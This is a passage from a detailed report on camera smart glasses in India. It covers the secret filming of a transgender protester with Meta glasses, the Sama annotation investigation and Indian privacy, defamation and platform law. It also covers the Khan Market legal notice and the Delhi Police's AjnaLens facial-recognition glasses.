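The terms of service for Meta's assistant allow it to process speech, text, images and sometimes video automatically, and users cannot turn this off, The Decoder reports. Meta can also share the data with third parties. According to the same article, Meta promises in its privacy policy to keep voice recordings for product improvement only if the user actively agrees. The people being filmed have no say in whether the wearer uses the assistant or agrees to let Meta keep the recordings.

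Lindblom told Rebelo that the images can also reveal more than the wearer asked about. Software can extract faces, voices, locations and the contents of documents on a desk, and may infer someone's health, religion, sexuality or immigration status. At the March protest, a picture taken to translate a placard could have contained this kind of information about the people standing behind it.

### The Sama investigation

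On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Göteborgs-Posten and Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation into where some of the footage ends up, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The reporters, who included Lindblom and the Kenya-based journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, spoke to data annotators in Nairobi who worked for Sama, an outsourcing company under contract to Meta. Data annotators label and describe objects in images and videos so that AI systems can learn to recognise them.

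Several workers had seen footage of people undressing, using the toilet or having sex, as well as banking details. One thought the wearers could not have known, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Fortune (2026) linked the footage to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. These accounts come from interviews and do not show how much of the material was intimate, but several workers described similar recordings.

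Meta replied that humans may review interactions with its AI. According to Kanchwala (2026), it did not directly address how such intimate footage had reached the annotators. Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cites the BBC. Ending the contract took the work away from people who had complained about it but did not by itself stop human review.

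A federal lawsuit in the United States quickly followed the Swedish report. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the original complaint argued Meta's privacy marketing had concealed the human review. The complaint also alleged that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's measures to anonymise the footage. If so, this weakens Meta's assurance about leaving the light off when the assistant uses the camera, which depends on removing identifying details.

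Outlook Business reports that Britain's data protection authority has opened inquiries into smart glasses and that European regulators are examining their effects on privacy. The article mentions no penalty or order against Meta.

### Can Meta's glasses identify faces?

Meta has not announced a feature that lets wearers identify strangers by their faces. The glasses can recognise objects and describe landmarks, but after the July protest Outlook Business treated facial recognition as something future versions might include. More than 75 civil liberties organisations had urged Meta not to add it, warning of stalking, harassment and mass surveillance. In October, Meta's Indian product page listed help with landmarks, recipes, translation and remembering where the wearer had parked, but not with identifying people. The third generation has the same privacy controls as before, according to Tom's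 Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*.

This separates them from the police's AjnaLens glasses, but the difference matters less once a recording exists. The recording is an ordinary video file once it is on a phone, and anyone with access to facial recognition software can search for a face from it.

Outlook Business reports that Meta is also developing prototypes with "always-on sensing", which would capture images and sound at intervals so that the assistant understands the wearer's surroundings. If Meta applied its current rule for assistant features to these glasses, they could photograph a crowd every few moments without lighting up.

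### What a stronger warning would cost blind users

Ashka Goyal, a 20-year-old from Raipur in central India, is completely blind and studies at the London College of Fashion. Goyal uses Meta's glasses to read labels, choose outfits and record videos for an Instagram page. A doctor affiliated with Britain's National Health Service recommended them in March. Goyal told Rebelo that they work far better than the OrCam MyEye Pro, a specialist device that cost 450,000 rupees, more than ten times the Indian price of the Meta glasses.

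Apar Gupta of the IFF does not think such uses excuse the product. Gupta told Rebelo that marketing cannot turn the glasses into an assistive device when their core function is surveilling people. But Goyal finds the glasses useful because of the camera. The audio-only glasses that Meta launched in September would avoid filming bystanders but could not read a label.

A light that came on whenever the camera was in use would be a fairly small burden for a blind wearer. The 2023 model already works that way, without any action by the wearer. The main drawback is attention from strangers. Wearers in the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues felt that the glasses carried a stigma, and they wanted signals that were conspicuous for bystanders' sake but also less noticeable ones for their own.

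Sound was the most popular extra warning in the survey by Wang and colleagues, with support from 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers, but it would be a heavier burden for blind users. Someone who uses the glasses to read labels all day would set off an alert each time, and blind people depend on their hearing to follow what is going on around them. Everyone nearby would also learn that the person was using the camera for help. In interviews with 20 designers, researchers and experienced users, Wang and colleagues found that anything that makes recording more obvious also disrupts the situation.

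Meta could reduce the conflict by adding a sound that plays only when the wearer saves or streams a video. Goyal would hear it while filming for Instagram, but could still use the glasses to read a label without setting it off. A bystander in a café would be much more likely to notice a secret recording. At Jantar Mantar, with people chanting through loudspeakers, the sound would probably help only those close to the wearer.

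## Who can be held responsible for a secret recording under Indian law?

No Indian offence clearly covers secretly filming a clothed person in a public place. Shubnam's best options against Parley are probably a complaint of abuse under the transgender persons law and a civil claim for invasion of privacy, though both have weaknesses. The main provisions of the DPDP Act, India's general data protection law, do not take effect until May 2027. Meta has conditional legal protection as the owner of Instagram. No Indian court has yet decided whether Meta owes any legal duty to bystanders as the maker of the glasses.

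### Criminal offences by the wearer

Ukkalam Rammohan Rao, a former cybercrime police officer, told Feminism in India that recording someone in a public place may be a moral offence but is not a crime. Criminal liability depends on what the camera captured, how the wearer behaved, and what he did with the recording. Most of the relevant offences are in the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), the criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024.

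| Offence | Whom it protects | Main requirement | Does it fit the March clip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyeurism (BNS, section 77) | Women | A private act, in a place that offers privacy | No |
| Stalking (BNS, section 78) | Women, against men | Following and repeated contact, or monitoring her online | Not on the known facts |
| Insulting a woman's modesty (BNS, section 79) | Women | Intent to insult her modesty | Doubtful |
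| Violation of privacy (Information Technology Act, section 66E) | Anyone | An image of a naked or underwear-clad private area | No |
| Abuse (Transgender Persons Act, 2019, section 18) | Transgender people | Harm to physical or mental well-being | Closest fit |
| Defamation (BNS, section 356) | Anyone | A statement or image that harms reputation | Depends on the editing |

Sharma explains that the voyeurism offence requires the woman to be somewhere that would reasonably be expected to give her privacy. She must also be undressed or in underwear, using a lavatory, or engaged in a sexual act not ordinarily done in public. Shubnam was standing in a saree at a demonstration, so neither condition was met.

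Section 66E applies in public places as well as private ones. A man who films up a woman's skirt on a crowded train can commit the offence, because she can reasonably expect that part of her body to stay out of view. But the section covers only images of the genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast, bare or in underwear. Rao's statement that the available provisions protect only women is true of the BNS offences of voyeurism, stalking and insulting modesty, but not of section 66E, which protects "any person".

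Stalking in person requires a man to follow a woman and repeatedly contact her, or try to, despite a clear sign that she is not interested. Shubnam's swearing was a clear sign. But the reports describe only one encounter, and Parley seems to have wanted a reaction for his audience rather than the "personal interaction" the section mentions. A creator who kept returning to the same woman wearing the glasses would be at greater legal risk.

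Section 79 is broader because it covers intruding on a woman's privacy even if she is clothed and outdoors. The prosecution must still prove that the man intended to insult her modesty. Mocking someone's politics or appearance may not meet that test.

Shubnam would also have to persuade a court that these offences protect transfeminine people. The BNS defines a woman as a female human being of any age. In 2025 the Andhra Pradesh High Court allowed a trans woman to use a law against cruelty to wives, which supports reading that definition broadly. A defendant could reply that Parliament has since deleted the right to a self-perceived gender identity from the transgender persons law.

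### The abuse offence and defamation

Section 18 of the Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 makes it an offence to harm or endanger a transgender person's physical or mental well-being, including through verbal or emotional abuse. A single act in a public place can qualify. A prosecutor could rely on the hostile questions that Apar Gupta of the IFF says Parley asked, and on Parley's decision to publish the edited clip. Parley could answer that strangers wrote most of the abuse, but he specialises in provoking anger and would find it hard to argue that the abuse was unexpected.

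The 2026 amendment, which the protesters opposed, weakens this option because it narrows the definition of a transgender person. If Shubnam's identity rests on self-identification alone, the abuse offence would no longer protect them, and the best-fitting charge against Parley for the filming could be lost. The definition's retrospective wording might even let Parley use this argument about events before the amendment.

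An offence under section 18 of the 2019 Act carries six months to two years in prison. Police generally need a magistrate's permission to investigate offences outside the BNS that have a maximum sentence of less than three years, so a complaint may not be investigated without a lawyer's help.

Criminal defamation carries up to two years in prison. It covers spoken or written words and "visible representations" that someone publishes knowing that they will harm a person's reputation. Parley could argue that the clip is true, because Shubnam did swear at him. But under the BNS, truth is a defence only if publication is for the public good, which would be hard to claim for a prank. Shubnam has a better argument if Parley cut out his own provocation and made Shubnam look like someone who attacks strangers for no reason. The clip would then have conveyed something false, even though every frame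 was real. The uncut recording would be essential evidence of the edit.

A defamation complaint goes directly to a magistrate, which might suit Shubnam, who told Rebelo that they avoid the police where possible. India has a cybercrime website and a telephone helpline, and an ETV Bharat guide quotes advice that a woman need not go to a police station to complain. But Shubnam could still end up dealing with officers after complaining online, because India's criminal procedure code requires a person who reports an offence electronically to sign the report within three days before police formally record it.

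### Suing the wearer

A civil court can order someone to take down a video and pay damages without finding that a crime occurred. In *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), the Supreme Court recognised a claim for damages when someone publishes private matters without consent. It also said that the position may differ for a person who "voluntarily thrusts himself into controversy". Parley could argue that a protester does that. Shubnam could answer that they joined a controversy about a bill and did not agree to become the subject of a prank.

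Gupta reads *Puttaswamy* as protecting people's privacy even in public, which strengthens Shubnam's answer. However, the Constitution mainly restrains the state. In *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that people can also enforce the rights to free expression and to life and liberty against private parties. But as Sharma points out, the judges did not say what remedy follows, so an ordinary civil claim is safer than one that relies on the Constitution alone.

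Sharma also notes that a bystander may never learn that a recording exists or who made it. Shubnam found out because the clip went viral under Parley's username. To sue Parley, Shubnam would still need his legal name and address. A court can order a platform to disclose account details, and a court order would also help against copies on other sites.

### When the DPDP Act will apply

The DPDP Act could eventually make this kind of case much simpler. It applies to anyone, including an individual, who decides why and how to process digital personal data, which includes recording, storing and publishing it. That person needs consent or one of a short list of other grounds, such as a medical emergency, and none of those other grounds covers pranks.

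One of the Act's two relevant exemptions is for an individual's "personal or domestic purpose". It would cover a tourist who films Jantar Mantar for the family album, but probably not a creator who publishes clips to build an audience, and earning money from the clips would make the exemption still harder to claim. Rebelo does not report whether Parley earned anything from the clip of Shubnam. Even if he did not, the exemption might not apply, because a public post on Instagram is hard to describe as domestic. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this view of a similar exemption in *Lindqvist* (2003), where a Swedish church volunteer had put details of her colleagues on a website without any commercial aim.

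The other exemption covers data that people have made public themselves, or that someone has a legal duty to publish. This is narrower than the exemption described in *Is someone recording you?* (Mago and Choudaha, 2026), a newspaper article by two staff members of a research centre at National Law University Delhi, which says that publicly accessible data falls outside the Act. The Act's example is a woman who posts her own personal data on social media while blogging. Parley could claim that anyone who attends a rally makes their face public, but being visible to passers-by is different from publishing a video, and it was Parley who published the video. The exemption would more clearly cover the reply that Shubnam posted on Instagram.

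In December 2026, these arguments are still about future cases. The government is starting the Act in three stages:

- In November 2025 it brought in the definitions and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints.
- In November 2026 the rules on registering consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw consent, took effect.
- In May 2027 the duties to give notice and obtain consent start, along with people's rights, most of the Board's enforcement powers, and the exemptions themselves.

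Parley filmed and posted the clip too early for these duties to apply. Copies still online in May 2027 might fall under the Act, since storing a video and making it available both count as processing.

Even then the Act will do little for many bystanders. Sharma points out that nobody has to tell people that a stranger's glasses have recorded them, whereas European law generally requires an organisation to notify people when it obtains their personal data from someone else. The rights to see and erase data cover only data that a person has previously agreed to let someone process, so they do not help a person who was filmed secretly. That person could complain to the Board that the processing was unlawful, but any fine goes to the government, and the Act provides no compensation.

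Applying the Act strictly to public filming would also have drawbacks, because the Act has no general exemption for journalism. An interpretation that required Parley to get consent from everyone in his video might also require a reporter to get consent from a police officer filmed hitting a protester.

### Is Meta responsible as the maker?

Meta's position is that the wearer is responsible for misuse. A spokesperson told Rebelo that the recording light makes it "clear the device is recording", and that the terms of service require users to obey the law and use the glasses respectfully. According to Mago and Choudaha, Meta's user guide advises wearers to respect people who do not want to be recorded and to switch the glasses off in places such as changing rooms.

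Gupta told Rebelo that Meta bears full responsibility "because it built both the camera and the platform". Meta chose a small light as the only warning to bystanders, and its own service then distributed the footage.

Terms of service are a contract between Meta and the wearer. They may help Meta recover money from a user or close an account, but they cannot take away any claim Shubnam has against the company, because Shubnam never accepted them. The light is a better defence because it shows that Meta took some precaution, but it also shows that Meta knew people might use the glasses to record others secretly. A court would have to decide whether the precaution was good enough.

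Gupta's argument combines two legal issues that a court would probably separate. A claim about the design would have to show that Meta owed bystanders a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused the harm. The biggest obstacle is that Parley chose to provoke Shubnam, edit the recording and post it, and courts are often reluctant to blame a manufacturer for what a customer does deliberately. A claimant could reply that secret recording is a predictable use of a camera that looks like ordinary spectacles, and that a clearer recording signal would have prevented some of it.

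The clip of Shubnam is an imperfect test of this because Shubnam had already noticed Parley's friends filming with a phone and reacted angrily. Meta could argue that a brighter light on the glasses would not have prevented the confrontation. Shubnam could reply that with a brighter light, they could have walked away from Parley too, or the volunteers could have stepped in before Parley had his footage.

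India's Consumer Protection Act, 2019 also allows suits against manufacturers over defective products, but it suits bystanders poorly. It gives claims mainly to people who buy or use a product, and it covers emotional distress only when the distress accompanies physical injury, illness or property damage. Negligence is therefore the more natural claim for a bystander. A suit over the device may involve several companies, since Meta sells its products in India through an authorised reseller, Savex Technologies.

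A German case may show how courts respond to complaints about the glasses' design. The consumer federation vzbv has sued Ray-Ban's parent company, EssilorLuxottica, and plans to take action against Meta because the glasses can record people unnoticed, according to Hindustan Times' *Ray-Ban, Meta face legal action in Germany over data privacy risks* (2026). A German ruling would not bind an Indian judge, but the evidence about the light could be useful in both countries.

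### Is Meta responsible as the platform?

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, known as the safe harbour provision, protects online services from liability for what their users post. Without it, a platform that hosts millions of videos could face a claim over any one of them.

A platform keeps this protection only if it follows the government's rules on due diligence and does not help users commit unlawful acts. It also loses protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful content and does not remove it quickly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such knowledge comes from a court order or a government notification, not from a user's complaint. The judges worried that platforms would otherwise have to decide millions of complaints and would delete lawful speech to be safe. Under this rule, the many reports from Instagram users did not by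 themselves end Meta's protection over the clip of Shubnam.

A platform can qualify for protection under Section 79 on the ground that it does not select who receives a transmission. Critics of Instagram can also argue that it did select recipients, because its recommendation system showed Parley's clip to people who did not follow him. In a 2016 copyright case about MySpace, the Delhi High Court accepted that a platform could process uploads automatically and keep its protection. A modern recommendation system does considerably more than that, but judges may still treat it as an automatic process.

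User complaints matter more under the government's Information Technology Rules of 2021, which require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting material that invades another person's privacy or harasses them on the basis of gender. Parley's clip fits both descriptions. An amendment in February 2026 shortened the rules' deadlines.

| What the platform receives | Deadline | Relevance to Shubnam |
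|---|---|---|
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 2 hours | Might cover the AI-edited pictures, but not the original clip |
| A court order or a government order | 3 hours | Covers the clip only if a court or the government orders its removal |
| A complaint about an invasion of privacy or gender-based harassment | 36 hours | Covers the clip |
| Most other complaints | 7 days | Not needed |

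Sharma observes that neither of the two fastest deadlines covers ordinary videos of clothed people. The 36-hour limit does cover them, but it is a deadline for resolving the complaint, and Instagram can meet it by rejecting the complaint within a few minutes. Users can report a video in the app or write to the grievance officer that large platforms must appoint in India. The officer has to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours. Rebelo mentions automated replies to people who reported the clip, but not whether anyone wrote to the officer.

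Someone who disagrees with the platform's decision can appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee, which the central government appoints. The committee aims to decide within 30 days. By then, a clip like Parley's would already have had most of its views, though an order could still help get copies removed.

If Meta broke these rules, it could lose safe harbour, but Shubnam would still have to prove that hosting the clip was itself a legal wrong, such as defamation or an invasion of privacy.

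### Why a copyright claim can work

YouTube removed the original video after Shubnam made a copyright claim. Platforms have stronger legal reasons to act on such claims than on privacy complaints. The Information Technology Act does not restrict anyone's rights under the Copyright Act. In the MySpace case, the Delhi High Court held that a copyright owner's specific notice can give a platform actual knowledge of infringement without a court order. India's copyright rules give some hosts 36 hours to block material after a written complaint. The hosts can restore it after 21 days if the complainant has not obtained a court order.

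American law has a similar effect on YouTube, Instagram and X, which are all American services. A platform in the United States risks liability for its users' copyright infringement if it ignores a valid notice, but it has broad immunity when users invade someone's privacy. Companies therefore built fast systems for copyright complaints and mostly set their own standards for privacy and harassment.

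The same systems are easy to abuse, because a platform may remove a video before anyone proves who owns it. Three cases in the Delhi High Court concern Instagram:

- The comedian Pulkit Mani says Meta removed two of his videos and recorded strikes against his page although the complainants had shown no proof of ownership, according to LiveLaw. Webindia123's *Delhi High Court issues summons in Pulkit Manis suit over copyright strikes* (2026) reports that Meta has since restored both.
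- A public interest petition describes an extortion scheme. Srivastava, in *Delhi High Court seeks response from Centre, Meta on PIL alleging misuse*, explains that extortionists edit a creator's new material into their own older posts, and then use the older dates to accuse the creator of copying.
- The content creator Mohit Kumar brought a case in which a judge questioned why Meta does not give everyone access to its copyright management tool. The judge compared the policy to "giving the key to the robber", as Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC asks Meta to explain its access policy* (2026) reports.

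Copyright is therefore a fast but unreliable remedy for someone in Shubnam's position. Parley made the recording and could have contested the claim. Shubnam might then have had to show YouTube that they had sued in order to keep the video offline. A claim also leaves the original file on Parley's phone, and knowingly making a false one can have legal consequences. The lasting solution would be for platforms to take privacy complaints as seriously as copyright notices, while giving uploaders a quick way to object so that politicians and companies could not use the complaints to suppress criticism.

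### The Khan Market notice

In August 2026 the IFF sent a legal notice to Meta and an Instagram creator on behalf of the man filmed on 24 July in a café in Delhi's Khan Market. A legal notice is a formal letter of demands that usually comes before a lawsuit, though some headlines said the man had already sued.

The man, whom the IFF calls Mr X, says the creator used Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Mr X had moved to another part of the café to get away from the creator's questions and comments. By 6 August the video had about 15,700 likes and more than 500 comments, several of which mocked him, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi man sends legal notice to Meta over covert recording*.

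Mr X reported the video on 27 July. Instagram had no reporting option for invasion of privacy, so he had to choose bullying or harassment. Instagram contacted him on 28 and 30 July, according to Outlook India's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Face A Privacy Test In India* (2026). It rejected his report and then refused another review. He also complained to Meta's grievance officer for India, who he says neither acknowledged the complaint nor decided it. If that is right, Meta missed the deadlines in the Information Technology Rules, and Mr X can use this to argue against its safe harbour.

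The notice demanded the following within seven days:

- removal of the video
- an apology from the creator
- preservation and disclosure of the evidence
- Rs 2.05 crore (20.5 million rupees, or about $210,000) in damages

The IFF accuses Meta of negligence and intrusion on privacy. It argues that the company designed the glasses to look like ordinary spectacles, with a recording light that people easily overlook. It says Meta should have foreseen the risk to bystanders and had a duty to protect them. According to ThePrint, the notice states that this liability "arises independently of its role as an intermediary".

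The most important part of the IFF's legal strategy is treating Meta as a manufacturer. Safe harbour protects a platform from liability for other people's content, but it does not clearly protect a company from a claim about hardware that it designed and sold. The IFF can therefore seek damages even if a court decides that Instagram handled the complaints lawfully. Meta can answer that the creator's conduct caused the harm and that the glasses have a recording light.

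Mr X has a clearer case than Shubnam in one respect, because the reports mention no second camera that could have alerted him. His attempt to move away also shows that he did not want the conversation. But a man cannot be the victim of stalking or voyeurism under the BNS, so he could not rely on those offences even if the creator's behaviour otherwise matched them.

No outcome was public by early December. The case could be among the first in India to seek damages from a smart glasses maker for a harmful design. If Meta settles it privately, other bystanders will still not know whether a court would accept the argument.

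### Restrictions on smart glasses in India

India has no national ban on smart glasses and does not require them to have a recording light. Mago and Choudaha call this a regulatory gap and contrast it with South Korea's stronger requirements. The gap also matters for products other than Meta's. The Indian eyewear company Lenskart has received more than 30,000 advance orders for its own smart glasses, according to their article.

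Individual institutions have set their own limits:

| Place | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Parliament | In December 2025 the Lok Sabha Secretariat asked MPs not to use smart spectacles in ways that compromise security or privacy |
| Indian Premier League cricket | In May 2026 the national cricket board banned them from the area for players and match officials |
| Symbiosis International University, Pune | Does not allow them in exam halls, and barred two students from a paper in May 2026 |
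| Temples in Ujjain, Puri and Kerala | Security staff have confiscated glasses or stopped visitors wearing them |

The notice to MPs was a request that covered only the parliamentary estate, according to Daily Excelsior's *Don’t Use Smart Spectacles, Pen Cameras In Parliament Complex, MPs Told*. IANS's *BCCI bans smart glasses within 'PMOA' in IPL, warns of strict penalties* attributes the cricket ban to the board's anti-corruption unit, which had learned that companies were selling the glasses to players and support staff. The Free Press Journal's *Pune* reports that an invigilator in the city recognised the glasses during an engineering exam.

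Institutions can often apply existing rules. Choudhury points out in *Ray-banned?* that smart glasses can count as a "communication device" under the Information Technology Act because they send sound and images. A place that forbids phones and cameras can therefore treat smart glasses the same way. The temples did this under their photography bans and, according to Feminism in India, let the visitors go after establishing that they had not been recording.

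This works where someone controls the entrance. Anyone can walk into Jantar Mantar, and protest organisers there have no power to search people or take their glasses. In March the volunteers could only ask people not to film.

Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, has announced an expert panel to write procedures for the use of smart glasses, according to Feminism in India. Sharma suggests that the central government could act under the Telecommunications Act, 2023, which allows it to set standards for equipment sold in the country. It could refuse to certify camera glasses unless bystanders can perceive the recording signal and wearers cannot turn it off. South Korea introduced a similar standard for phones in 2004, which requires a shutter sound of 60 to 68 decibels.

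Other countries have begun to restrict where people may wear the glasses. *England and Wales Ban Meta Glasses From Courts* (Soni, 2026) reports that courts there confiscate them at the door. Norway plans to propose a temporary ban in places where the public regularly gather, including parks and public events, according to *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Norway's measure is closer to the situation at Jantar Mantar. A similar ban in India would need an exception for blind people who use the glasses to find their way or read signs, and police would have to enforce it at protests where they may be wearing smart glasses themselves.

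## Which smart glasses have Delhi Police officers worn, and what can they do?

Delhi Police have publicly announced one model of smart glasses, the AjnaLens facial-recognition glasses for the Republic Day parade in January 2026. These compare faces with a list stored on the officer's phone. In July, officers at Jantar Mantar also wore consumer camera glasses, which several outlets identified as Meta's. Police have not explained who owned the consumer glasses, what they were for, or where any footage went.

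### The Republic Day glasses

AjnaLens is a brand of Dimension NXG, a Mumbai company. Devesh Kumar Mahla, the additional commissioner of police for New Delhi, showed the glasses to reporters on 21 January, five days before the parade. Officers, including sub-inspectors, were to wear them at entry points and in crowded places along the route. Mahla said the force had bought an adequate number but would not disclose the cost, according to Firstpost's *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI.

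The glasses were a small addition to an operation that had about 10,000 police officers in the district, more than 3,000 CCTV cameras and three rounds of physical checks for pedestrians. Their advantage is that officers can wear them into a crowd. Republic World's *How AI Smart Glasses With Colour-Coded Alerts Will Strengthen Delhi Police Security* (2026) notes that police can patrol with them without a stationary camera van. Police also planned to put the same facial recognition software in moving vehicles.

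This coverage came out before the parade, so it describes what police expected the glasses to do rather than how they performed.

### From the camera to the coloured box

Police described the following process in January:

1. A camera in the frame captures the faces in front of the officer.
2. The glasses pass the images to an app on the officer's phone.
3. The software compares each face with an encrypted database stored on that phone.
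4. If the similarity score passes the threshold, the software flags the person.
5. The officer sees a red box around a face that matched and a green box around one that did not, and can check the details on file.

The alerts appear on the phone, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Delhi Police to Deploy AI Smart Glasses With Facial Recognition*. An officer may therefore have to look down at it and then find the person again in a moving crowd.

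A green box means that the software found no sufficiently similar face on the phone, and a red box means that the face resembles one on the list. Mahla told reporters that green "clearly indicates that the person has no criminal involvement", but a green box would also appear if the software missed a wanted person or the police had no photograph of them. Mahla also said that red means the person has a criminal record. However, the match could be wrong, and even a correct match may not be a convicted criminal, because the list also includes suspects and "proclaimed offenders", people a court has declared to be evading arrest.

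Mahla also said that officers could apprehend a person immediately if needed. An officer who has learned that red means "criminal" may compare the two faces less carefully before doing so.

The glasses also have a thermal camera, which police say helps to find concealed weapons and metal objects. Thermal cameras measure the heat that surfaces give off, so they cannot show what is under cloth, but a cold object held against the body can leave a cooler patch on the clothing over it. A water bottle or a phone can leave a similar patch, so a thermal image can give an officer a reason to look again but cannot identify a weapon. The contrast is weaker in Delhi's summer, when the air is nearly as warm as skin, and a thick winter coat can hide a weapon altogether.

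### Conflicting figures

Later accounts of the glasses give different figures from those in January. They include *Smile, You're At A Protest*, a newsletter from Decode, the technology reporting arm of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, and *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026), a Supreme Court petition by the MP A. A. Rahim. The petition cites a 2022 Delhi Police reply to a request under India's Right to Information Act.

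| Detail | Figure or description | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on the phone | About 65,000 | Police, January |
| Faces on the phone | Over 10,000 | BOOM, July; no source given |
| Similarity threshold | 60% | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, January; no named official |
| Similarity threshold | 60% to 80% | BOOM, July; no source given |
| Similarity threshold | 80% | Police reply of 2022, about an earlier system |
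| Connection | "Linked in real-time" to the police database | PTI's paraphrase of an official, January |
| Connection | Offline, with the database on the phone | Police, January |

The figure of 65,000 has the best source because police gave it when they presented the glasses, according to ANI's *Delhi police to use AI-enabled smart glasses for Republic Day 2026 security* (2026). BOOM's figure of "over 10,000" does not strictly contradict it, and could be a minimum from the manufacturer's specifications or the size of a smaller list loaded for the protest.

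A longer list means more innocent people set off an alert. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and checks each of 10,000 protesters once. A list of 10,000 faces would produce about 100 false matches, and a list of 65,000 about 650.

The 80% threshold comes from an answer about the facial recognition software that Delhi Police acquired in 2018, mainly to find missing children. Police gave the answer more than three years before they presented the glasses, so it doesn't establish what threshold the glasses use. BOOM may have combined this older figure with the 60% reported in January. Both percentages are minimum similarity scores, not the chance that a match is correct. Each developer chooses its own similarity scale, so 60% in one program may be stricter than 80% in another. On the same scale, a 60% threshold would flag more people than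 an 80% one, including both correct and false matches.

Reports also differ on whether the glasses need a live connection to the police database. PTI reported that they would be linked to it in real time, and in The Patriot's *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026), an official speaks of records "stored in the central database". But Mahla also told PTI that the phones "will carry the full database of criminals", and police told ANI that the glasses would work without an internet connection. Most likely, police copy records from a central database to each phone, which then matches faces within seconds, and "real time" refers to the speed of the match rather than a live link.

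The glasses work offline, so they keep running when a crowd overloads the mobile network or during an internet shutdown like the one reported in parts of Delhi on 20 July. But the phone's copy of the records goes out of date, so if a court clears someone, the glasses could keep flagging that person until police update every phone. A stolen phone would contain tens of thousands of police records, protected only by the encryption.

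### Can the glasses see through a disguise?

Mahla said the software would recognise wanted people despite make-up, a mask, a cap, a beard or a cut on the face, even from a photograph taken 20 years earlier. "Changing looks will not work," he told PTI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes a more cautious claim, that the system "can still attempt identification" from an old picture. *Delhi Police To Use AI-Powered Smart Glasses For Republic Day 2026 Surveillance* (Rahul M, 2026) repeats the claim about masks and disguises, and all these reports rely on the police's own description.

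BOOM reports that the glasses have no published error rates or independent audits. Tests of other products make the claim look exaggerated. In July 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 89 algorithms on photographs with digitally added masks. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. Developers have since improved their software for masked faces, and NIST found much lower error rates in some newer products. NIST's tests of searches through police photographs also show that algorithms miss more people as the photographs age, although the best ones still perform fairly well.

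NIST's mask tests checked whether two photographs showed the same person, as a passport gate does. Identifying someone at a protest with smart glasses is harder, because the software has to search a whole list using a brief view of a person who may be moving or looking away. A mask also leaves the software with fewer features to compare.

At the July sit-in, students told The Indian Express that the constant monitoring had led many of them to cover their faces. BOOM reports that police used algorithms trained to identify people wearing masks. A scarf might still prevent identification, but protesters cannot count on it.

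### Who wore smart glasses in July?

In the best-known sighting, Sandeep Lamba, an Additional Deputy Commissioner of Police, wore smart glasses at Jantar Mantar on 20 July. Rebelo reports that Lamba was filmed slapping a woman protester during that day's march to Parliament, and that he was no longer posted at the protest site by 23 July. In *Protest Surveillance*, a column for The Quint, Pahwa writes that Decode spotted the glasses and their camera, but that it is "not clear what capabilities these smart glasses have".

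Kava and Karunakaran describe images of Delhi Police personnel wearing Meta glasses while others filmed with phones and camcorders. Brut's *Why Is Delhi Police Using AI Surveillance At The Jantar Mantar Protest?* also mentions officers in Meta glasses, and BOOM refers to photographs of officers in consumer smart glasses but doesn't name a brand. A statement by SFLC.in, a digital rights group in Delhi, lists smart glasses among police equipment, but it relies on press reports, so it is not a separate sighting.

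BOOM says officers at the sit-in wore the AjnaLens model. The New Indian Express reported that police identified people at the protest using glasses with facial recognition, video analytics and thermal imaging, together with CCTV and social media videos. Outlook India's *Meta's AI Glasses Can See, Hear and Record* repeats this in an article about Meta's products, so readers could think that Meta's glasses had matched protesters' faces. The listed features fit the AjnaLens glasses much better than Meta's.

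Rahim also alleges that officers at the sit-in wore AjnaLens glasses, and attaches procurement records to his petition. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* quotes his lawyer, Menaka Guruswamy, telling the judges on 13 August that "spectacles are used". The records can show that police bought the glasses, which police had already made public in January, but not that anyone wore them in July. Rahim says his facts about the protest come from various reports, so his petition may repeat the same journalism rather than confirm it.

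It is still quite likely that officers used the AjnaLens glasses at the sit-in, because police owned them, had announced them for use in crowds, and were using other facial recognition equipment there. A deployment order or a photograph clear enough to identify the model would make the case much stronger.

### What a photograph can show

| Question | What a photograph can show | What would settle it |
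|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | The frame and the position of the camera, if the picture is sharp | The device itself or a purchase record |
| Was it recording? | Sometimes a lit recording light | The files and their timestamps |
| Did the police issue it? | Nothing certain | The force's equipment register |
| Where did the footage go? | Nothing | Records from the phone and any online accounts |

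An unlit recording light in a photo of Meta's glasses is weak evidence that they weren't recording, because the light blinks during a video and the photo may have been taken between blinks. The glasses' AI assistant can also use the camera without turning on the light, which Kimery (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*, considers a serious weakness in the company's privacy case. But an officer might also wear the glasses all day as sunglasses and never record anything.

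A sighting of Meta glasses is also poor evidence of live facial recognition. Meta had been developing such a feature under the name NameTag, and WIRED found its code in the glasses' companion app in June. The feature did not appear to be switched on, according to *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). Meta called the feature exploratory and removed the code on 5 June, according to *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026). The removal came more than six weeks before the march to Parliament.

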